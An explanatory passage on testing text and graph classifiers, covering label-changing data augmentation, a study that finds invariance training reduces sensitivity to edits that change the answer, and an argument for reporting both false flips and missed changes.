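Training on edits that change the label need not reduce accuracy. Harel-Canada and colleagues trained BERT on six datasets of different sizes, and label-changing edits, mostly blends of two texts with a mixed label, gave the highest accuracy in 16 of 18 cases. But they compared the best of seven label-changing methods with the best of two label-preserving ones, which favours the label-changing group.

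The clearest evidence on the trade-off comes from outside language. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, trained models to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a graph. Attaching extra points through a single link can't change which of the original links belong to the set, but attaching them through two links can. The right answer is certain in both cases, so no correct output is counted as an error.

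Invariance training reduced violations from 2.9 per cent of pairs to between 0.5 and 2.0 per cent. But the models also responded less often to attachments that did change the answer, with the rate falling from 97.6 per cent to between 66 and 79 per cent. Per 100 pairs of each kind, training thus prevented at most 2.4 violations and caused 19 to 32 missed changes. When Dong and Qin instead changed the answer by lowering the cost of one original link, the models still responded about 99.5 per cent of the time. A tester who used only this second kind of edit would have missed the drop in response to attachments.

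Dong and Qin avoided the trade-off by running a normally trained model separately on each tightly connected part of the graph. They saw no violations, and the model still responded to edits that changed the answer. Text has no exact equivalent of this method. Correcting spelling before classification might come close for typos, since it removes them without teaching the classifier to ignore anything. But a spelling checker can also replace a rare word with the wrong one.

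### Reporting both rates

Let v be the share of pairs in which the label flips although the right label stays the same, and u the share in which the label stays although the right one changes. A classifier that always answers "yes" has v = 0 and u = 1. More generally, if flips have nothing to do with whether the right label changed, then

u + v = 1

so a classifier can reach any value of v without paying attention to meaning. A fall in v is therefore only evidence of improvement if the tester also reports u. Invariance tests measure v, and directional tests that require a different label measure u, so reports should give both. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does something similar for models that match captions to images, with one measure of invariance and two of sensitivity.

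The two sets of edits should also be of the same kind, given what Dong and Qin found. If a developer has trained a triage classifier to ignore irrelevant sentences, testing it on antonyms is not enough. The tester should add "I live near the station" to a message about a cough and check that the label stays the same, then add "I am now coughing up blood" and check that it becomes "urgent".
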